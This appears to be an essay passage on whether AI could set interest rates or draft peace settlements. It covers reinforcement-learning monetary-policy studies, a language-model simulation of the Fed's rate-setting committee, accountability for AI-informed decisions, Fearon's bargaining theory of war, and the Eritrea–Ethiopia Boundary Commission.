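*Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) simulates an economy in which people lose faith in the 2% target once inflation rises above it. The program received inflation, the output gap and the previous interest rate, but not r* (the neutral interest rate) or the economy's equations. Its loss was still 11% lower than that of the Taylor rule, which was given the exact value of r*, and 6% lower than that of the best-tuned version of the rule. When Flak gave the Taylor rule an r* with realistic measurement errors, the rule's loss rose by 17%.

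The program also learned to keep output slightly below its sustainable level. Flak thinks this may be insurance against bursts of inflation. A human committee that kept some people out of work as insurance would have to defend that choice to Congress.

*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine learning methods in a linear economy fitted to data from 1955 to 2025. Each quarter, the basic methods could raise or lower the rate by half a percentage point or leave it unchanged. One of the simplest methods did best. It divided possible economic conditions into a table of 1,512 combinations and learned which move worked best in each. Its average loss was 615, compared with 681 for a deep neural network and 683 for the Taylor rule. But Wang and colleagues call the difference between the top two methods negligible, and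 another simple table-based method came last, with a loss of 786.

A policy of never changing the rate had a loss of 715, less than 5% worse than the Taylor rule. The small gap probably reflects a weakness in the simulation. The Fed tends to raise rates when inflation is high, so high rates and high inflation appear together in past data, and a simple fit to that data may understate how much higher rates reduce inflation.

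| Experiment | Simulated economy | Comparison | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinterlang and Tänzer | Linear | Fed's actual rates | 6% |
| Hinterlang and Tänzer | Neural network | Fed's actual rates | Over 43% |
| Flak | Linear | Taylor rule | None |
| Flak | Expectations shift above 2% inflation | Taylor rule | 11% |
| Flak | Expectations shift more strongly | Taylor rule | 49% |
| Flak | The Fed's own large model | Taylor rule | 5% |
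| Wang and colleagues | Linear | Taylor rule | 10% |

The gains depend heavily on the economy the researchers assumed. They also trained and mainly tested each policy in the same model, so a high score shows only that the policy works well in that model. Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested their linear policies in eleven other models, where the policies generally kept the economy steadier than the usual rules did. This is better evidence, but it still comes from models rather than a real economy.

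All three experiments also assume that people would respond to interest rates in the same way whatever policy the program adopted, which is the assumption Lucas warned against. Hinterlang and Tänzer think the error is small, because the Fed was already aiming for low inflation in the period they studied. Flak leaves the problem for later work, but hopes that reinforcement learning can help, since it has produced programs that beat human experts who adapt to them at games such as Go. However, a simulated game of Go has exactly the same rules as a real one, whereas nobody knows the economy's rules well enough to simulate it exactly.

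Researchers are now trying more varied simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model of the eurozone in which a trained policy performed better than a conventional method when northern and southern countries suffered different shocks. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, designed a test that puts one language model in charge of six simulated economies and reports the model's results in each, along with its worst performance. They warn that the model's choices would depend on the equations in each simulator and should not guide a real central bank.

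### The case for rules in 2026

Uncertainty about AI's economic effects has given supporters of rules a new argument. Warsh has suggested that AI will raise productivity enough to justify lower interest rates. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by about a factor of ten. It wants the Fed to follow a rule based on observed conditions such as inflation and unemployment, so that rates would adjust to an AI boom when it appeared in the data.

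The Fed's recent forecasts support this. According to the Cato Institute, the Fed saw no chance earlier in 2026 that it would raise rates, but it raised them in September. Outsiders made the same mistake. In *Q&A on Kevin Warsh*, Brooks (2026) said in June that he expected the next move to be a cut, because he thought layoffs caused by AI would hold prices down.

This is a good argument against basing interest rates on a guess about AI, but a weaker one for the Taylor rule, which needs estimates of r* and of the level of output the economy can sustain. A productivity boom would probably change both, and the figures for inflation and unemployment do not measure either.

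Rules work less well in a crisis nobody foresaw. On 15 March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the Fed cut its policy rate almost to zero. The latest official figures still showed inflation just below 2% and very low unemployment. With r* at 0.5% and an output gap of zero, the Taylor rule would have given a rate of about 2.2%. Once the slump appeared in the data, the rule's rate would have been too low to be practical. With inflation at 1% and output 10% below its sustainable level, the rule gives −4%, far lower than any central bank has set. The formula also has no term for buying bonds or lending to banks, which the Fed did on a huge scale that spring.

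A supporter of rules can answer that the central bank should set the formula aside in an emergency, but whoever decides what counts as an emergency then has a great deal of discretion. Taylor himself accepts that the line between rules and discretion is hard to draw in practice.

### What better reasoning would change

In March 2020, the FOMC responded to the news and cut rates before the official figures changed. A superintelligence could have done the same. It could also notice when people moved their savings into new kinds of account, or when the economy entered conditions that its training had not covered, so the objection that a rule is too rigid would not apply to it. In a 2017 speech that Flak quotes, Jerome Powell doubted that a simple equation could safely replace judgement in any activity so complex and important. That is a reason not to let the Taylor rule set rates automatically,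 but it is not a reason to reject a system that can weigh as much evidence as a committee.

A superintelligence would still lack some of the information it needs. In one of Flak's tests, a program that was not given r* had a loss about 20% higher than one that was. When the program was given neither r* nor the output gap, the loss was about twice as high. Flak used the same learning method each time and changed only the information the program received. A superintelligence would probably estimate r* better than people do, but its figure would still be an estimate. The Lucas critique would also apply, because nobody has ever lived under an AI that sets interest rates, so its first years in charge would be an experiment.

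Someone also has to decide what the system should aim for. Hinterlang and Tänzer gave inflation and output equal weight, while Wang and colleagues gave unemployment half the weight of inflation. Flak chose weights that would penalize the Taylor rule about equally for inflation, output and changes in the interest rate. These are choices about who should bear the losses in a bad year, and greater intelligence does not settle them. The time horizon matters too. In early checks by Dubey and colleagues, cutting rates in a simulated recession scored worse than doing nothing, because the score covered only a short period.

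Economic theories also go out of date, and someone has to challenge them. *Federal Reserve Structure and the Production of Monetary Policy Ideas* (Bordo and Prescott, 2023) credits the Fed's regional banks with doing this. The St. Louis bank promoted monetarism, and the Minneapolis bank helped develop the theory of expectations behind the Lucas critique. The Fed's board in Washington tried to limit some of this work in the 1970s, but Bordo and Prescott argue that the work led to better policy in the long run. If one AI replaced the whole system, there might be nobody inside it to challenge the theory it used.

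A superintelligence that reasons its way to each decision would have as much discretion as a committee, so the arguments for rules count against it too. Friedman liked the idea of a computer because it would have no discretion to misuse. A rule is also easy to check, since anyone with a calculator and an estimate of r* can work out what the Taylor rule recommends and compare it with what the Fed did. Taylor has suggested that central banks could report more fully on how they use rules. An AI could do the same by publishing a formula in advance and explaining every departure from it, so outsiders could at least see when it was relying on its own judgement.

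## A simulated Federal Reserve committee

In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the Fed's rate-setting committee rather than the economy. They had a language model play all twelve voting members, who debated and voted, and compared the results with the Fed's decisions at 218 meetings. The match was so close that an opinion newsletter, Blockworks' *SimFOMC*, described the AI as "ready to replace the Fed".

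### How a simulated meeting works

Each simulated member is a copy of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, instructed to act as a particular official. The instructions draw on the official's biography, known views and recent speeches. Hawks favour higher rates to keep inflation down, while doves worry more about jobs and usually want lower rates. One copy, for example, plays Warsh as a hawk who thinks productivity gains from AI justify cuts for now.

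All the members receive the Fed's previous statement and the same economic figures, as officials had them at the time, before later revisions. In runs on current data, they also get a news summary and a report on each region, which the program writes from web searches. These reports are not always reliable. The printed sample for the Dallas district in July 2025 leads with tax receipts from March and includes a steel plant in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, which is in the Atlanta district.

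The meeting has six steps.

1. Each member privately recommends a rate and states how confident it is, from 0 to 100%.
2. The chair names the main difficulty, such as high inflation alongside a weakening job market, without giving a preferred rate.
3. In the first round of discussion, members assess the economy but do not mention rates. Junior members speak first, so that senior ones don't sway them.
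4. In the second round, each member gives the rate it now favours.
5. The chair proposes a single rate, and may revise it if enough members signal that they are uncomfortable.
6. The members vote. If a majority dissents, the proposal fails and the median of the members' preferred rates becomes the policy rate.

Confidence determines how easily a member changes its view. The program converts a confidence of c into an uncertainty of 25 × (1 − c)/c basis points, so a member who is 50% confident has an uncertainty of 25 basis points and one who is 80% confident has about 6. If a colleague argues for a rate 25 basis points higher, and the argument also has an uncertainty of 25 basis points, the first member raises its preferred rate by 12.5 basis points and the second by about 1.5.

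Kazinnik and Sinclair tuned the threshold for dissent so that simulated members dissented about as often as real ones have, in roughly 4% to 8% of votes. The realistic amount of dissent in ordinary meetings is therefore a result of this tuning rather than a finding.

### How closely it matched the Fed

The 218 meetings run from February 2000 to June 2026. On average, the simulated committee's rate was 8.3 basis points from the real one. The two rates were within 25 basis points of each other at 94% of meetings, and the simulated committee correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change at 91%.

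Those figures are less impressive than they look, because the Fed left its rate alone at 144 of the meetings. Always predicting no change (a random walk) also comes within 25 basis points 88% of the time. The 74 meetings at which the Fed changed its rate are a better test.

| Method | Average error, all meetings (basis points) | Correct direction, all meetings | Average error, 74 rate changes (basis points) | Correct direction, 74 rate changes |
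|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same members' opinions, combined by a formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| Random walk | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The simulation clearly predicted the Fed's decisions at these meetings better than the random walk and the Taylor rule did. But the Taylor rule is a formula for what the rate should be, and it doesn't account for the Fed's habit of moving in small steps, so its poor predictions don't make it worse policy.

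The simulation usually got the direction of big rate changes right but their size wrong. In March 2020 it cut the rate to 0.78%, while the Fed cut it almost to zero. In 2022 it tended to raise rates by half a percentage point when the Fed raised them by three quarters.

Kazinnik and Sinclair call the test "conditional" because they reset the simulation to the Fed's actual rate, statement and membership before every meeting. This is a reasonable way to study single decisions, but it means errors never build up from one meeting to the next, and the simulation is always given the previous rate, which is usually close to the next one.

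For an earlier version, Kazinnik and Sinclair also ran an unconditional test, in which each simulated decision became the starting point for the next across 214 meetings. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank (ECB), commented on that version in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* and noted that accuracy was "much lower" in this test. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the unconditional test used annual economic data, often from the previous year. But the test was also lenient, because the inflation and unemployment figures came from real history and never responded to the simulated rates. An AI that set the actual policy rate would have to start each decision from its own last one and from the economy's response to it.

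### Did it remember the answers?

When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o to recall past Fed decisions without any economic data, it correctly stated the rate change for 97% of meetings. They think the simulation did not rely on this memory, because nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings the model could recall correctly. The simulation's average error was also similar before and after the model's training data ended in October 2023. It was 8.2 basis points for the 196 earlier meetings and 9.1 for the 22 later ones.

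This is fairly convincing evidence about the size of the errors, though 22 meetings is a small sample. The results for direction are weaker. The simulation got the direction right 78% of the time in the most recent period reported, compared with 91% overall. That period covers 23 meetings and nearly matches the time after training.

Forecasts made before a meeting avoid the problem. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions of a cut at that month's meeting and a rise in June, and the Fed did neither. A corrected version of the program gets both right, but only in hindsight. In their paper, dated 12 July, they predicted 3.583% for the July meeting. The Fed kept its range at 3.5% to 3.75%, according to Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents*, so the prediction was about four basis points below the midpoint. Yet when they ran the July meeting on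 newer data for another experiment, the simulated committee chose 3.81%, which counts as a rise by their scoring. The Fed did raise rates in September.

A nearly correct rate can also hide mistakes about individual members. In simulations that began from March 2026 data, Lisa Cook and Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, were doves. The real Kashkari voted for a rise in July, and Cook did the same in October, according to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*. Inflation had worsened by then, and a new run would have used more recent speeches.

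The simulated members vote only on a rate, so the simulation leaves out some disagreements. At the real meeting in April, three members dissented because the Fed's statement hinted at a future cut, as Daily Sabah's *US Fed holds rates steady again, signals possible cuts amid rare dissent* reports. Holm-Hadulla criticized the rate-only vote in March, pointing out that committees also decide what to tell the public and whether to buy bonds.

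Other researchers have built similar committees. Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) described an early one in *MiniFed*. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) report 93.75% accuracy in *FedSight AI* for meetings in 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) justifies simulating individuals on the grounds that many earlier studies treated the FOMC as a single decision-maker and missed how its members' beliefs develop.

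### Pressure, membership and discussion

Kazinnik and Sinclair then used the simulation for experiments that nobody could run on the real Fed. In the first, the president demands a rate of 2.625% at the July 2026 meeting, one percentage point below the actual rate. In one version, he influences only the chair, who proposes a rate closer or equal to 2.625%, and the other members aren't told why.

Pressure on the chair barely changed the committee's decision. It chose 3.81% with no pressure and 3.80% when the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted. Whenever pressure had shifted the chair's proposal, eight to eleven of the other eleven members voted against it, and the committee adopted the median of their preferred rates instead.

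In the other version, the president campaigned in public and every member knew about it. The campaign contained no economic news, but the final rate was about 10 basis points lower than under private pressure. When the president demanded a rate one percentage point higher, public pressure raised the result by about 11.5 basis points. In both cases, the members moved roughly a tenth of the way toward what he asked for. A voting rule can't prevent this, because if every member's opinion shifts, the median shifts too. Ten basis points is small for one meeting, but Kazinnik and Sinclair think repeated drift of this kind over many meetings fits the historical evidence on presidential pressure.

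It is unclear how much of this applies to people. A language model may drift toward a number simply because the number appears in its instructions, and Kazinnik and Sinclair ran each case only five times. The real committee raised rates in September despite Trump's public demands, but this doesn't show that the demands had no effect, since it might have acted sooner without them.

The vote also would not protect against someone who could retrain the AI, because all twelve simulated members run on the same language model.

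The second experiment changed who sat on the committee. In its scenario, unemployment rises from 4.3% to 5.4% while core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, stays a little above 3%. Over four meetings, the committee with its actual 2026 members cut rates by 66 basis points. When Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four members with well-known doves from the past, it cut rates by 124. With four hawks instead, it raised them by 43. The final rates under the doves and the hawks differed by 168 basis points, although the economic data were identical.

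In separate tests, replacing Powell with Warsh as chair made almost no difference, and telling the committee to focus only on inflation raised the rate by about 6 basis points per meeting during the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022. The 168-basis-point gap grew over four meetings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it averages 42 basis points per meeting. So the descriptions of the members' personalities mattered much more than the written goal. A legislature that delegated rate-setting to such a system would need to control those descriptions as well as the mandate.

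In the third experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair removed the discussion and combined the members' initial opinions directly. The average error fell slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 basis points, so discussion had not brought the members' rate any closer to the Fed's. It did help them agree, since removing just the first round, or the chair's opening remarks, raised dissent by about 40%.

The design may explain this. As Holm-Hadulla observed, the simulated members all have the same information, so they have few facts to teach each other. A real regional president might have spoken to employers nobody else in the room had met. The accuracy measure is also a problem, because Kazinnik and Sinclair count any departure from the Fed's actual rate as an error. If discussion had led the simulated members to a better rate than the Fed's, their score would have fallen.

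### Predicting a decision and making a good one

An AI that can predict the Fed's interest-rate decisions would not necessarily make better ones, since a perfect copy of the committee would repeat all its mistakes. Blockworks' newsletter argues that an AI that can reliably anticipate what you will write, say and do can also do your job, but this doesn't show that it would set rates better than the Fed.

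In January 2022, the Fed left its rate near zero even though consumer prices had risen by 7% in a year. Many economists now think it waited too long to raise rates. The simulated committee chose 0.42%, almost 30 basis points higher, and this counts as one of its twelve largest errors because the score measures how far its choices were from the Fed's. Later that year it raised rates more slowly than the Fed did. That also counts as error, but by then the Fed was probably right to move quickly. A perfect copy of the Fed would have had no error, even though it would have started raising rates just as late.

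The simulation also needs a real committee to imitate. It uses the Fed's latest statement and, in current runs, members' speeches, in which they often reveal what they intend to do. If an AI replaced the members, there would be no new speeches. In their March slides, Kazinnik and Sinclair present AI agents as tools for studying how policy is made, "not as replacements for policymakers".

### What evidence of better decisions would look like

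The natural way to test an AI is to have it publish its own recommendation for every meeting of a human committee. The two would agree at most meetings, and those meetings would provide no evidence about which is better.

Suppose the committee keeps the policy rate at 3.9% but the AI recommends 4.4%. The AI forecasts that in 18 months inflation will be 3.2% at the committee's rate, or 2.7% at its own rate, with slightly higher unemployment. If inflation turns out to be 3.2%, the first forecast was right, which is some evidence that the AI understands the economy. But nobody can check the second forecast, because the rate it depends on was never set. Economists could estimate what would have happened, but their estimate would depend on which model of the economy they chose.

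The evidence would also accumulate slowly. If the AI disagreed with the committee at two of its eight meetings each year, there would be twenty disagreements in a decade. Each rate decision influences prices for a year or more, so the effects of different decisions would overlap, and an oil shock could obscure several at once.

Forecasts are easier to judge. Fed officials publish theirs every three months. In September 2026 they expected inflation of 3.7% for the year and a return to 2% only in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates, sees more tightening*. An AI could publish its forecasts on the same day, and anyone could later compare both with the official figures. There would be little reason to let the AI set interest rates unless it forecast better than the committee over several years. Better forecasts would count in its favour, but it would still have to show that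 it could choose sensibly between lower inflation and more jobs.

Publishing the AI's recommendations before a meeting could spoil the trial. Investors would trade on them, and committee members might move toward the published recommendation, as the simulated members did under public pressure. A central bank could avoid this by sealing each recommendation with a verifiable date and releasing it after the vote. Kazinnik and Sinclair planned something similar for their forecasts from July 2026 onward, storing each one publicly five to seven days before the meeting, with the odds from two prediction markets. Their forecasts predict what the Fed will do, but a trial of the AI's judgement would need to record what it thought the Fed should do and what it expected to happen if the Fed did otherwise.

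### How central banks use AI now

Central banks mostly use AI to help their staff understand the economy. Since the end of 2022, the ECB has used a machine-learning model to assess the risk that inflation will be higher or lower than its economists expect. The model draws on 60 variables, including wages and the prices that firms expect to charge (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*). It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts past periods by simple questions, such as whether wages were growing faster than a certain rate, to find those that resemble the present. The model then uses what inflation did after those periods to estimate a range of likely outcomes.

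In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of that range lay above the ECB's official projection for core inflation, and core inflation came in 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. This result is encouraging, but Arce and colleagues work at the ECB and their comparison covers only one year. The model also had an advantage, because staff updated its forecasts several times a quarter while the official projections appeared only once a quarter.

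Warsh expects much more from AI. In Bangkok on 16 October 2026, he said it would fundamentally change how central banks conduct monetary policy, according to RTP's *IA vai transformar política monetária e aumentar produtividade, defende presidente do Fed*. He thinks central banks will be able to process enormous amounts of data as events happen and separate real changes in the economy from temporary noise and measurement errors. An essay in The Wall Street Journal made a similar case in June, noting that inflation figures arrive weeks late and that statisticians revise employment figures months later. Faster data would help, as it would have in March 2020.

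Warsh was less certain about AI's effect on the economy. He said AI was raising demand before it raised supply, and that nobody knew what it would do to employment over the next 12 to 18 months. The Business Times' *Fed's Warsh sees US resilience, mum on rate-path view* reports that a task force advising the Fed on AI, productivity and jobs scheduled its first public hearing for 16 November.

Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of Russia's central bank, is more doubtful about using AI to set rates. According to Gazeta.ru, she said that AI learns from old data, which limits what it can do while the structure of an economy is changing. Her bank uses AI to work on complaints and to make texts clearer. The simulated Fed's results partly support her view, since it did worst in the unusual conditions of 2020 and 2022. But human officials also learned their economics from the past, so her argument counts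 against an AI only if the AI adapts more slowly than they do.

The AI boom may be the kind of change she has in mind. In July, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) warned that the boom is making it harder to interpret the signals central banks rely on. The paper is by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Spending on data centres and chips adds to demand, which pushes prices up. If AI also makes workers more productive, the economy can supply more, which holds prices down. Strong growth could come from either, so a central bank could mistake a spending boom for higher productivity and keep rates too low, or make the opposite mistake and slow the economy for no reason.

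Aldasoro and colleagues recommend moving gradually and watching the data. An AI setting interest rates would have the same difficulty, with no earlier AI boom to learn from.

### Who answers for an AI-shaped judgment

In all these central banks, people still make the final decision. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) argues that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI that influences which risks officials take seriously has already influenced the decision. The officials remain legally responsible, but they may be unable to explain a judgement based on a forecast they can't reconstruct. An algorithm cannot defend the decision in public or take responsibility for a mistake.

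She wants central banks to keep a record whenever AI plays an important part in an analysis. The record would show what the system produced, who reviewed it, what weaknesses they found, whether anyone questioned or overruled it, and who took responsibility for using it. The ECB could probably do this for its inflation model, which can show how much wages or expected selling prices contributed to a forecast. A member of the bank's rate-setting council could give that explanation to the European Parliament and defend it.

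A committee of language models would be harder to hold to account, even though it would produce far more explanation. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated members give reasons for every rate they propose, but removing their discussion barely changed how closely the committee matched the Fed. The discussion may therefore have had little effect on the rate the committee chose, and legislators who read the transcript might not learn why it chose that rate.

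## Ending wars by delegation: negotiators, boundary commissions and treaty bodies

When the FOMC changes the policy rate, the new rate takes effect whether or not banks and borrowers like it. A peace settlement usually has no such authority behind it and lasts only while both sides prefer it to fighting, so whoever drafts it has to satisfy both.

### What a settlement has to solve

War kills people and destroys much of what the two sides want, so some peaceful division would nearly always leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments so often fail to agree on one.

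Suppose country A would win a war over a territory with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth a tenth of the territory, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the territory to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. B does better than war as long as A gets less than 0.7, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, where p is A's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the losses A and B would suffer, so it widens as the expected losses grow.

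Small changes to the example can make the range disappear.

| Situation | Smallest share A will accept | Largest share B will let A have | Splits both would accept and keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| A thinks its chance is 0.8, but B thinks A's chance is 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | None |
| A's chance is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does | 0.65 | 0.55 | None |

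The second row shows the effect of private information. Each government knows things about its own army that the other does not. They could share this information, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, it would have helped Russia defend against it.

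In the third row, neither side can trust the other not to attack first. This is a commitment problem, like the one that made a government's promise of low inflation unbelievable. It can also arise when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.4 today but will be 0.6 from next year, and that a war would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value every year. From next year A can demand 0.7 of the territory, leaving B with 0.3. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year. Over ten years, fighting is worth as much to B as owning the whole territory for five years, while peace is worth only 3.7 years of ownership, even if A hands over everything for the first year. Both countries would prefer a permanent split, with 40% for A and 60% for B, to war, but nobody can hold A to it once A is stronger.

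Fearon's third explanation is that some goods are hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy city. He doubts that this often causes wars, because countries can usually add money or other concessions to the bargain. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible goods are really another commitment problem. Two countries that cannot split a town could toss a coin for it, which would give each half its value on average without a war. But the loser might fight anyway. Sending the dispute to an arbitrator whose ruling neither side can predict is much like tossing that coin.

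A superintelligence could probably estimate the chance of victory better than any general staff and search through far more combinations of concessions. But if both governments asked it to mediate, each would have a reason to lie to it. Country A, which would settle for 0.5, does better by telling the mediator that it needs 0.65. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain, unless an outsider subsidises the deal. The proof rests on the parties' incentives to lie, so it applies however clever the mediator is.

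A mediator that could find out the truth for itself would have an advantage. It could count tanks in satellite images, though it could not tell from them how many deaths a government would tolerate. Gartzke (1999) goes further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that if wars begin because of what governments do not know about each other, then whether a particular crisis ends in war will look largely random to an outside observer.

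### How states limit their negotiators

A foreign ministry normally gives its negotiators written instructions, often including the least they may accept. These instructions are a mandate, like a central bank's, but they usually have to stay secret. If the other side learns the minimum, it will offer little more. Secrecy also means the public cannot easily judge whether a negotiator, human or AI, followed the instructions.

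The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out who can commit a state. A negotiator may need "full powers", a document in which a state names the people who may act for it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do not need one. If someone without authority agrees to a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

Secret instructions give a state much less protection. If a negotiator with authority to commit the state ignores a limit on that authority, the state cannot use this to escape the treaty unless it told the other side about the limit beforehand. A government that gave an AI such authority would run the same risk. Because the convention refers to "a person or persons", an AI probably could not hold full powers today, though it could draft every clause for a minister to sign.

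Most important treaties also need ratification, often after a vote in the legislature. Between signing and ratifying, a state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can still decide not to join.

The European Union adds checks before and during the talks. The European Commission usually negotiates trade agreements, but the member governments must first authorise it to begin. They can give it detailed directives and appoint a committee that it must consult during the talks. They then decide whether to sign, and many agreements also need the European Parliament's consent. In 2012 the Parliament rejected an international anti-counterfeiting agreement by 478 votes to 39, although the EU and 22 of its member states had already signed it. This system would suit an AI negotiator fairly well, since people could stop it at several points. The committee would be useful only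 if its members could understand what the AI was conceding and why.

Ratification also changes the bargaining. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes a game on two levels, in which negotiators must satisfy both the other side and their own public. If A's legislature will reject any share below 0.65, A's negotiators can truthfully say they cannot accept less. The range then shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.7, which may get A a better deal. But if B's legislature also refuses to let A have more than 0.6, no deal will pass, even though both governments would prefer one to war.

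### When the voters or the legislature refuse

President Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in person after the First World War. The treaty created the League of Nations, whose members promised to protect one another's territory. Wilson took no senator to the talks in Paris, although the US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty and his opponents had just won control of the Senate.

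Senator Henry Cabot Lodge offered to accept the treaty with reservations. The most important was that the United States would have no duty to defend other League members unless Congress agreed. Wilson told his supporters to vote against that version. In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with the reservations and without them. In March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 for a version with reservations, seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The United States never joined the League and made a separate peace with Germany in 1921.

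After four years of talks in Havana, Colombia's government signed a peace agreement with the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, in September 2016. Six days later, voters rejected it in a referendum by 50.2% to 49.8%, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of 13 million. Many objected to the light sentences for rebels who confessed to serious crimes. The two sides reopened the text, changed dozens of points and signed a new version in November. Congress approved it within a week, without a second referendum, and the FARC handed over its weapons the following year.

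A better negotiator might have avoided the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles, since Lodge had made his terms public. Colombian voters' rejection of the 2016 peace deal with the FARC was harder to foresee. Polls had predicted an easy win, and a hurricane may have kept supporters on the Caribbean coast from voting. The date was chosen weeks earlier, when a superintelligence would have known no more than anyone else about the weather that day.

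### The Eritrea–Ethiopia Boundary Commission

Ethiopia and Eritrea tried to prevent later refusals by agreeing in advance to accept whatever a panel of judges decided. Eritrea had become independent of Ethiopia in 1993. In May 1998 the two countries began fighting at Badme, a small town on their border, and the war killed about 100,000 people.

On 12 December 2000 the leaders of Eritrea and Ethiopia signed a peace agreement in Algiers, which took effect on signature. Each government would choose two members of a five-person boundary commission, neither of them its own national, and those four would choose a president. The commission's decisions on the border would be "final and binding". Algeria, the United States, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization of African Unity signed as witnesses. The text of the agreement appears in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated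 12 December 2000 from the Permanent Representative of Algeria* (2000).

The commission had a deliberately narrow mandate to find the border laid down by colonial treaties of 1900, 1902 and 1908, using those treaties and international law. The two governments expressly barred it from deciding *ex aequo et bono*, meaning according to what is fair rather than what the law requires. It could not give Badme to one side and compensate the other, or draw the line around villages simply because that would be kinder.

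The Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission delivered its decision in The Hague on 13 April 2002. All five members agreed, including the two whom Ethiopia had chosen, and both governments announced that they fully accepted the decision, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission*. But the text was unclear about the town of Badme, and each government told its people that it had won the town. Ethiopia's foreign minister said that the commission had "unequivocally confirmed" Badme as Ethiopian, according to BBC News' *Controversy Over Horn Border Ruling* (2002).

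In March 2003 the commission stated plainly that Badme was in Eritrea and refused Ethiopia's request to change the boundary. The president of Tigray, the Ethiopian region next to the border, warned that local people might not accept the decision (Pambazuka News, *Tigrayan officials warn of clashes over Badme*, 2003). In May, Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, who had signed the Algiers Agreement, called the decision on Badme "wrong and unjust" (Pambazuka News, *Border ruling with Eritrea unfair*, 2003).

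The commission still had to mark the border on the ground with pillars. It marked part of the eastern section in 2003 but could not begin in the centre or west, where Badme lies. In November 2006 it instead used images and computer models of the terrain to calculate where each pillar should stand, and gave the two governments a year to agree on placing real ones. When they did not, it ruled that the calculated positions were binding and finished its work. The border was then legally complete, but Ethiopian troops remained in Badme. The UN peacekeepers watching a buffer zone inside Eritrea had no power to make either army obey the ruling, and they left in 2008 after Eritrea cut off their fuel.

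### Would a better ruling have helped?

Ethiopia had some reasonable complaints. Picard and Yihdego argue in *Ethiopia and Eritrea* that the commission worked too fast, cancelled planned visits to the border and left important questions for the marking stage, which it never properly carried out. They also report that it put Fort Cadorna more than 20 kilometres from its real position. The commission warned in its decision that its coordinates were "not necessarily final". Picard represented Ethiopia before the commission, so this is the losing side's case, but an error that large is serious in a border ruling.

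A superintelligence with access to the archives and satellite images could probably have avoided that mistake. It could also have stated clearly in 2002 which country Badme was in, before Ethiopia's leaders told the public they had won it. That might have mattered a good deal, because a government finds it harder to accept a defeat a year after announcing a victory.

Picard and Yihdego's other main complaint is that the line cut through long-established communities. This is more an objection to the mandate than to the judges' skill. The two governments had told the commission to apply colonial treaties and had ruled out decisions based on fairness. An AI with the same mandate would have faced the same limit. If it had broken the mandate to avoid dividing these communities, Eritrea would have had a good reason to refuse the ruling.

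A second commission, also created at Algiers, made Ethiopia's position look morally stronger without changing the border. It dealt with claims for war damage, and ruled that Eritrea had broken international law in 1998 by attacking Badme while Ethiopia was peacefully administering it. Together, the two commissions found that the town belonged to Eritrea but that Eritrea had seized it illegally. Both governments accepted the claims commission's decisions, which required each to compensate the other, but according to Picard and Yihdego, neither paid. Even when both sides accept a ruling, someone may need to collect the money. The two governments could have reduced this problem, without the help of a superintelligent AI, by depositing funds with a third party before the judges began work.

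### Acceptance in 2018, and war again

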